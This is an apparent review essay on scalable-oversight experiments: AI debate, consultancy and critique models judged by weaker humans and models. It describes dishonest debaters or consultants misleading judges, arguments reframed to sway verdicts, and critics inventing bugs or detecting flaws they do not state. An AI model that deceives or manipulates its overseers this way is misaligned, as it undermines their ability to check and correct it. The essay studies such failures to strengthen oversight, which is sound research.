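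On such tasks, a reading failure is hard even to define. Nobody can compute *d′* and *c* without knowing which outputs are bad. The substitution test can still locate a difference, but nobody can check which side is right. Prover-estimator debate also needs a reference, since it treats human judgment in the last round as the truth.

Taking the experts' majority view as the right answer is a practical substitute, but the majority can be wrong. Most physicists in the 19th century accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and an overseer who shared that view would have been marked correct. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers may not get the chance, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

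When experts disagree, a single vote can also change the majority verdict. If a panel of five votes three to two that a safety argument holds, one changed vote would turn an overseer's correct approval into a false acceptance, even though what the overseer saw, believed and did stayed the same.

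## Debate experiments that hide the source from the judge

Most debate experiments use questions with a known right answer, so nobody has to rely on experts who may disagree. Many use hidden-source tasks, which make the judge weaker than the debaters by withholding the source text from the judge.

### How the design works

The questions usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The question writers had read the whole passage, and people working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. Debate researchers mostly pick the hardest questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the passage but people with unlimited time got right. They usually keep two answer options, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

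Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*:

1. Two debaters receive the question, a full science-fiction story and one answer each to defend.
2. In each of three rounds, both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time and mark any quotes from the story.
3. A quote checker ignores punctuation and capital letters and searches the story for the quoted words. It labels exact matches as verified and other marked quotes as unverified.
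4. The judge reads the question, both answers and the transcript, but not the story, and picks an answer. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotes.

Hiding the story makes the judge and the debaters diverge at the evidence stage by design. General knowledge is almost no help because the story is fiction, so the judge is in the position of Reviewer A, who never saw the failed test. The judge sees small pieces of the missing evidence in verified quotes and otherwise relies on the debaters' accounts of it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story.

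The judge still has to interpret the quotes, so the arguments might also help at the reading stage. The experiments differ in how well they separate this from help at the seeing stage.

### Two early studies with no gain

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 crowd workers, acting as judges, 90 seconds with the whole passage. Some had only the passage, others also had excerpts that a writer had picked to support each answer, and others had the excerpts plus a written argument for each answer. In the largest group of questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the passage alone to 73.3% with excerpts, but adding arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

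Perhaps the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. The same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding counter-arguments and allowing up to five minutes per judgment. Judges had excerpts in every condition. Under the standard incentives, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant.

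Both groups in this second experiment had the passage and the excerpts, so it tested whether arguments help a judge who already has much of the evidence, and found no detectable effect.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time.

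Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the team added consultancy partway through data collection, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at supplying evidence. Per round of debate, it quoted about a third as much new text as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for humans.

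Judges did worse with consultancies than with debates, even though human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%. This suggests that debate doesn't help just by showing the judge more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges find a debater's claim more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, so they need fewer quotes. Another possible reason is that a dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the one passage that matters. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

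### Judges with the full text

Khan and colleagues used stronger models as debaters and tested both model and human judges. They also gave a model judge the full text of the story, which amounts to the first step of the substitution test.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
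| Full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The last human figure comes from readers in the original QuALITY study, who answered a slightly different set of questions. Access to the story raised the model judge's accuracy from chance to 92.5% without changing how it reads or decides, so nearly all of its failure without the story was at the evidence stage. Debate closed about 60% of the gap but was still a worse source of evidence than the story.

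Michael's and Khan's teams both read the transcripts of wrong judgments and recorded why the judge had erred. The table sorts the main causes by stage, which is an interpretation, since neither team used these stages. A single mistake can have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong judgment | Stage | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
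| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Evidence | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side chose or used evidence badly | Evidence | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked or misread a clear point | Reading | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | Reading | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | Action | 8% | 25% | – | – |

Evidence problems are the most common cause of mistakes in every column. The percentages for Michael's team rest on only about 25 mistakes per condition, while Khan's team examined 161 in total. Stopping early is also hard to classify, because the judge is deciding what to do with a half-formed belief but also misses any evidence that would have come later.

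### What happens when the judge can see everything

If debate mainly supplies missing evidence, it should help much less when no evidence is missing. Khan and colleagues found early signs of this. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from GPT-4's debates on general-knowledge questions either.

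Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three of them, only the debaters could read the source:

- QuALITY
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles
- a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the right answer

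The other six tasks hid nothing from the judge. Five were text tasks that covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA without the explanation. The sixth used college-level questions with images.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges on the text tasks, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. Each judge also answered without help and, on the hidden-source tasks, with access to the article.

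| Judge | Hidden-source tasks: debate compared with no article | Open text tasks: debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-source tasks, every judge did best when given the article itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a stronger model's debate about it. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference compared with the judge answering alone.

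Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the open tasks. Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters, so it gains little from their arguments. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, debate helped little or not at all.

### Does debate mainly relay evidence?

Khan and colleagues tested this most directly by comparing transcripts that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because arguments made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. Human judges seem to have worked similarly, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes.

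Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a different way to take debate apart. They trained a small model to debate QuALITY questions and another to act as a consultant, then tested four arrangements that each add one ingredient:

| Arrangement | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
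| Ensembled consultancy | The judge scores each side separately, and the scores are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The judge reads both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Each side can answer the other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, and the chance to reply accounts for at most two. Even those two may come from differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained. One-round debates, which allowed no reply, produced equally accurate judgments. Kenton's team likewise found no significant loss of accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

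These results fit poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on each side exposing the flaws in the other's argument. Arnesen and colleagues can't tell whether their debaters failed to produce real refutations or the judge failed to use them.

Debate in these experiments can fairly be described as mostly relaying well-chosen evidence from both sides. That also explains why Michael's consultants could quote more than debaters but help the judge less. Competition seems to improve the choice of evidence as well. As Arnesen's team trained debaters to win, the number of quoted words in their speeches rose by 96% and judge accuracy rose by four points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge quoted less, though that trend was barely significant, and the judge became no more accurate.

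The comparison between hidden-source and open tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks differ in more than what the judge can see. The hidden-source tasks ask the judge to find and interpret a passage, while the open ones include arithmetic, logic and science. Kenton's team looked at 12 wrong judgments by Gemini Pro 1.5 on the logic task and traced 11 to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In those cases the judge had all the evidence and a correct criticism, so it failed in reading them. Debate helped little on such tasks, perhaps because the judges were poor rather than because the arguments were useless. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges' training favored answering questions directly over assessing debates, and suggest training judges to assess debates.

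The two versions of GPQA come closer to a fair comparison because they use the same questions. But the debaters also learn the right answer from the explanation, so the hidden-source version has better-informed debaters as well as a wider evidence gap. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and debaters fixed and give the judge the article, the debate, both or neither. Kenton's protocols cover all of these except giving the judge both. The nearest substitute is the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues. It found no benefit, but its judges had limited time and its written arguments were less interactive than Michael's live debates.

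### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

Debate's advantage over consultancy is the most consistent result in this literature, and it held on every task Kenton's team tried. Its significance depends on whether consultancy is a reasonable baseline.

In the standard version, the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael's team did this to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound right to people who can't check it, and to have the judge start from even odds, as in a debate. But a model that usually knows the right answer would seldom argue for the wrong one unless told to. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigning wrong answers this often probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same criticism and lets the consultant defend its own answer.

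When the consultant's role is forced, comparing consultancy with debate also mixes two differences. A debate has an opponent, and it gives the judge evidence for both answers, while a consultancy gives evidence for only one. Double consultancy removes the second difference, and in Arnesen's experiment it did nearly as well as debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges come to agree with AI advice, notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in that experiment.

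Kenton's team tested a more realistic version called open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. They reused existing conversations in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was right for 88% of the hidden-source questions, 84% of the open text questions and 71% of the image questions. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and an opponent attacks it.

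Judges in open consultancy were about as convinced by a consultant who was wrong as by one who was right. In open debate, they were somewhat more likely to reject a right answer but much better at catching a wrong one. Overall accuracy doesn't show this advantage, and on the hidden-source tasks it was higher in open consultancy than in open debate.

As an invented example, suppose a consultant is right in 88 cases out of 100. A judge who always agrees is 88% accurate but accepts all 12 wrong answers. A second judge, helped by an opponent, accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. This judge is only about 85% accurate, rejecting roughly nine right answers and accepting six wrong ones. The second judge is still preferable if accepting a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one.

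The fairer baseline shrinks debate's advantage in accuracy, and reverses it on some tasks, but leaves a benefit that matters for oversight. If the judge's verdicts are used to train the model, a judge who agrees with everything will reward the model's mistakes along with its successes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring this more directly, by how much better a model scores under a given method when it tells the truth than when it deceives.

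None of this affects the comparisons with a judge who has no help or a judge who has the full text, because those comparisons don't involve a consultant. They also bear most directly on the evidence stage.

### Newer models and other tasks

All the model judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and judges have improved a great deal since. Khan's team found that stronger judges gained more from debate on hidden-source questions, so that gain may have grown. On open tasks, the gain could have grown or shrunk, since a stronger judge can follow a debate better but also needs it less.

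Later studies have more often extended the comparison with consultancy than repeated the original design. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), vision-language models debated image questions on which they disagreed, and judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human and model judges of factual claims were also more accurate with debate. Results on fully visible tasks now look less negative than in 2024, since Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairs of newer models on code and logic puzzles. However, they agree that part of the earlier gain on hidden passages came from retrieving evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also says that verified quotes and privileged access to the text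 limit what the QuALITY experiments can show, and tests judges who differ from the debater in other ways.

None of these studies uses current judges to compare hidden-source and open versions of the same questions. Anyone who runs that comparison with QuALITY will need to check whether the judge already knows the stories, which are in the public domain. Michael's team warned in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge scored no better than chance without the text, which suggests that memory wasn't helping it. A newer model might remember enough of the stories that the source would no longer be hidden from it.

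## Debate experiments on how people weigh what they are told

When judges cannot see the source, debate mostly gives them evidence they otherwise lack. Four studies of human judges come closer to showing how people weigh what they hear. In three, researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs, and in the fourth, they kept the facts almost fixed and changed how one side argued.

### Science questions, with beliefs recorded first

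*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement and ten pairs of more specific claims. On that last topic, the false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly at supersonic speed. In one pair of specific claims, about US policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

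Each judge chose between the general statements, then between the specific claims, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. A second group instead questioned a single consultant, which defended an assigned claim. A third group read a debate but then answered a different question on the same topic.

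| What the judge had | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

The contrast between debate and consultancy looks larger than it is because the debate group started ten points lower. Judges who start at 41% accuracy would reach 50% by guessing again at random. Chance could also explain the gap in final accuracy, which was 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy. The individual changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong claim to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right claim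 and 18 to the wrong one.

Judges' prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Those who had chosen the true general statement went from 62% to 70% correct on the specific claims. Those who had chosen the false one went from 20% to 44%, so they improved more but were still wrong more often than right. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, since the two debate groups ended at almost the same accuracy. The data are too imprecise to establish this. The 58.4% accuracy is not significantly better than chance (the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%), and the true difference between the two groups could exceed ten percentage points in either direction.

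### New facts or better weighing?

These debaters had no secret text, but they knew far more about the topics than most judges did. In a debate on the supersonic question, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other denied that anyone had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use. A judge who had never heard of Concorde gained a fact, which is help at the evidence stage, and anyone who accepts that fact has little left to weigh. But nobody checked the debaters' statements, so the judge also had to decide which debater to believe, which is part of reading. The experiment therefore can't separate the evidence stage from the reading stage.

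A judge who answers a related question correctly may have learned a useful fact rather than become better at weighing arguments. For example, knowing that Concorde flew helps with other questions about supersonic aircraft. The action stage probably plays little part, since judges picked the claim they thought was correct and had no reason to fear one kind of mistake more than the other.

The researchers' instructions may make debate look more effective than it is. Debaters had to stay consistent with the general statement behind their claim, so the one with the false claim had to deny that working supersonic aircraft exist. A dishonest debater free to choose any argument could have picked one that was harder to refute.

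The experiments with model judges offer some evidence about which stage matters more. Unlike the human judges, the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, and most started at around 85% or higher. Debate significantly improved only one of the five proprietary models, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. If so, much of the human judges' improvement came from new facts. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because people and models differ in many other ways.

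The team also tried giving models false beliefs through their instructions. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are weak evidence of how models read arguments, because the instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

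### Judges with strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject in which many people have a stake. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, assessed claims about the disease. The debaters and consultants, all copies of GPT-4o, could draw on reference sources, so the study has a built-in evidence gap between them and the judges. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

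In the debate condition, mainstream judges and skeptics started out almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62%. A person's general outlook apparently does little to predict whether they will judge a narrow claim correctly. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still not know how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Debate raised both groups to about 70%. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group from 63% to 56% and raised the skeptics from 59% to 64%, so debate had a clear advantage over consultancy only among mainstream judges.

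Judges in this study changed their minds much as judges did in the science-question study. The table shows how many switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and how many did the reverse.

| Judges | Right answer lost: consultancy | Right answer lost: debate | Wrong answer corrected: consultancy | Wrong answer corrected: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 44% | 11% | 41% | 35% |
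| COVID-19, low initial confidence | 41% | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| COVID-19, moderate confidence | 36% | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| COVID-19, high confidence | 27% | 13% | 42% | 33% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers about equally often, but debate led far fewer people to abandon right ones. Part of this advantage exists because consultancy is a weak baseline, since about half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer unopposed.

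The COVID-19 judges responded somewhat to the quality of the case even when they heard only one side. When a consultant argued for the right answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched, but 51% of those who had been right still switched when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

### Beliefs about the AI

Judges may also have beliefs about the model they are overseeing. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answers were right on three out of four questions. Everyone made a first guess, questioned the model and answered again. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

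Reading both arguments made people less deferential. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold increase for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. They finished at 73% and the others at 69%, both below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

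More evidence did not reliably fix this deference. In a second experiment, participants could check the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

### Panels of judges

If individual judges are unreliable, a panel might do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this both by counting votes and by letting judges talk.

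After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study.

The members of these groups never met, and simple arithmetic can explain most of the improvement. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

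3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 43% for *p* = 0.45 and 62% for *p* = 0.58. The individual judges in these groups improved by 13 points, which in this range the formula converts to a gain of about 19 points for the group. Voting changed only the rule for turning the judges' beliefs into a verdict, not their evidence or how they read it, so it works at the action stage. Voting also magnifies errors when most judges are wrong. Groups in which most members had started with the false general statement were right only 42% of the time after the debate.

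Discussing a debate did not make human judges more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Adding two AI models to the discussion, each arguing for one side, produced no significant gain either.

Discussion among model judges helped some panels and hurt others. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion without forced consensus raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the earlier point that overseers who share errors can't correct each other. However, the judges in the mixed panels also had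 different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

### The same facts, presented differently

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closest to holding the evidence fixed. They built debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. Both debaters knew the whole story and could interpret its facts but not invent new ones. The judges had not read the story and first heard its facts in the two opening speeches.

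The team then rewrote one side's later speeches to make its case more persuasive through framing, length, wording or faulty reasoning. They left the openings and the other side's speeches unchanged. They altered the speeches of the culprit's accuser as often as those of the innocent person's accuser, so they could measure persuasion separately from truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit.

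To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues fitted the model

logit P(judge sides with first speaker) = *α* + *βX*

where *X* is 1 if the first speaker's case was altered, −1 if the second speaker's was, and 0 if neither was. The fitted model puts the chance of siding with the first speaker at 69.3% when that speaker's case was altered and 52.0% when the opponent's was. Half of this gap is the reported shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four kinds of alteration range from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none is significant alone.

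Since the facts barely changed, this looks like an effect on reading. Several details make its size uncertain, however:

- The team used six AI models to screen the altered debates. They kept a debate only if the alteration moved at least one model toward the altered side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore describe alterations that had already worked on a model, though training a debater to win would also select for what works.
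- The alteration that lengthened a case also added a supporting reason, so those judges had slightly more to go on. It had the largest estimated effect, but the other three estimates are between 7 and 9 points, so it doesn't account for the whole result.
- The raw numbers are lopsided. Judges sided with the first speaker in 71% of unaltered debates, 67% of debates in which the first speaker's case was altered, and 50% of those in which the second speaker's was. Compared with the unaltered debates, only changes to the second speaker's case seem to have helped. With just 72 judges of unaltered debates, this may be noise.

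Speaking order appeared to matter more than any of the alterations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order never varied within a story, and the debater accusing the culprit spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest. Four stories are too few to separate an advantage of speaking first from an advantage of arguing an easier case. By contrast, the model judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) favored the second speaker when debaters took turns.

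Judges had difficulty spotting the alterations. After giving their verdicts, 55% of the judges of altered debates reported bias, compared with 49% of the judges of unaltered ones. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. Those who did had chosen that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%). Noticing the bias may have protected them, or people may have found bias more easily in a case they had already rejected.

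One story shows how judges can weigh evidence differently. A diamond necklace disappears at a party, and the suspects are a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet and a colonel with unusually large pockets. The guest took it. Of the 34 judges who based their explanation on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of the others thought the colonel's pockets gave him an opportunity. This doesn't prove that attending to physical evidence makes people more accurate, because a judge who cites the heel marks has more or less already named the guest.

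### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

One reason for optimism is that people with false beliefs can still learn from debate, even on a contested subject. The honest side may also have a natural advantage. Carro and colleagues found that models debating moral and other subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. If that also applies to factual questions, a model whose own answer is correct should be less persuasive when it argues against that answer.

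On a pessimistic reading, the gains appear where judges lacked facts. In the detective debates, where both sides drew on the same story, judges identified the culprit about half the time, no better than chance, whether or not anyone had altered the arguments. The flaws in these debates were also ones that an attentive reader could in principle find, unlike those in obfuscated arguments.

The results don't show that debate makes people worse at weighing evidence. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the cases without a debate and did not ask judges for a verdict beforehand, so they can't tell whether the arguments helped or hurt the judges' decisions. They also altered only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might partly cancel out.

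The two readings are compatible if debate is good at getting facts to people but does little to improve how they weigh those facts. That is the most natural interpretation of these studies, but none of them tests it directly.

### A design that could tell facts from weighing

An experimenter could adapt the cleaner comparison suggested for hidden-source tasks by giving judges a checked list of the debaters' facts, the debate, both or neither. If the list alone helped judges as much as the debate did, the debate's value would come from the facts it supplied. If judges with both did better than judges with only the list, the arguments would have improved how judges read those facts.

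Judges should state a probability before and after the debate, and say which of the listed facts they accept. Researchers could then distinguish a judge who never believed a fact from one who believed it but drew the wrong conclusion. To study the action stage, they could vary the penalty for each kind of mistake and see whether verdicts change while the stated probabilities stay the same.

The science questions would suit this test poorly, because a checked list that mentions Concorde gives the answer away. Detective stories would work better, since people can read the whole story and still disagree about who did it. The experimenter could also show altered arguments to judges who have the full story, to see whether the arguments still sway them. If they do, the problem is in the reading. If the effect disappears, presentation may have mattered only because the judges had too few facts to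 check the arguments against.

Such an experiment would need roughly 600 judges per group to detect an eight-point difference in accuracy between two groups with the usual 80% power, several times as many as in any single condition of the science-question study. It would also need many more than four stories, or the difficulty of a particular mystery could again be mistaken for an effect of the debate.

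## Critique experiments in which a second model points out flaws

The detective debates kept the facts nearly fixed and changed how one side presented them. Critique experiments also hide little from the judge, who has the task, the finished output and a second model's comments on the output's flaws. A judge can still lack evidence in practice, for example by opening a file but never looking at the line that matters.

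### What a single comment can change

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. A user wants a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The critic quotes this check and comments that it is insecure, partly because someone could give another directory a similar name. A file in "/safedir-old", for instance, would pass.

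The quote shows the reviewer where to look, which helps someone who skimmed past the line. That is a failure at the evidence stage. The claim that the check is insecure helps someone who read the line and thought it was fine, which is a failure at the reading stage. An experimenter could separate the two effects by highlighting the line for all reviewers and adding the claim for only some of them. The experiments below gave reviewers both the quote and the claim.

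A critique can also affect the action stage. A reviewer who sees a list of complaints may become stricter and reject sound work along with bad work. Counting the flaws reviewers catch is therefore not enough to show that critiques improve oversight.

### Human reviewers and planted flaws

OpenAI researchers ran two early experiments with human reviewers. In the first, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

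Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone.

Those numbers could just mean that people accept whatever a model suggests. To check, the team had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw that the writer recorded. Reviewers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without them. The writers also judged whether the other flaws that reviewers reported were real, and accepted 71% of the reports from reviewers with critiques and 73% from those without, so the extra reports were not noticeably worse.

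Part of this gain probably comes from the evidence stage. The instructions told reviewers to read only as much of the text as they needed, and the texts were thousands of words long, so a critique could alert them to a part they had skipped. The results don't show whether reviewers had skipped the relevant passages or read and misjudged them. This check also used only flawed summaries, so it doesn't measure how often critiques turn people against good ones. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

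### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested how much models leave out by comparing three abilities of the same model:

- Generating: how good is a single answer from the model, on average?
- Discriminating: if the model writes two answers and keeps the one it scores as less likely to be flawed, how good is that answer?
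- Critiquing: if the model instead criticizes both answers, and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism, how good is that answer?

If discriminating gives better answers than critiquing, the model's private score contains information that its written critiques don't. This happened with the summaries. The gap was about the same for larger and smaller models, because critique writing and the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones improved with model size at about the same rate.

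The pattern varied across tasks with known answers. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and a critique names a clause that fails. There too, the model was better at recognizing that an answer was wrong than at naming a failed clause. With addition and multiple-choice reading questions, it was better at critiquing answers than at recognizing wrong ones.

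A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw. When scoring a summary, it might recognize the style of a writer who tends to make mistakes, without detecting any mistake in that summary. A person also filters out invalid critiques before they count, which gives critiquing an advantage and could make the measured gap too small.

Here the overseer and the model differ at the reading stage, and critique can't resolve the difference. The model's score implies that the answer is flawed, but the overseer gets no reason to agree. The model is in a similar position to the debater who can show that a number isn't prime but can't name a factor. The overseer could be given the score alone, but would have to trust it instead of checking it.

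### Critics for code, and the bugs they invent

McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and explain each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic sometimes missed the bug. The same contractors then compared and rated critiques of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train a GPT-4-based critic called CriticGPT.

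Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular libraries, and then because some bugs were hard. The reviewers may have made fewer comments because they searched less, which is an evidence problem, while not knowing a library is a reading problem.

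The critics also invented bugs. Both models did this far more often than people did, although training reduced the rate. There is a trade-off, because a critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs and also report more false ones. The team could adjust the balance by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality rating + *λ* × number of passages criticized

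A larger *λ* favors longer critiques, which is much like moving a threshold. Training on the inserted bugs, however, made the critic both more thorough and less prone to false claims in a closely matched comparison.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. A second contractor preferred these joint reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

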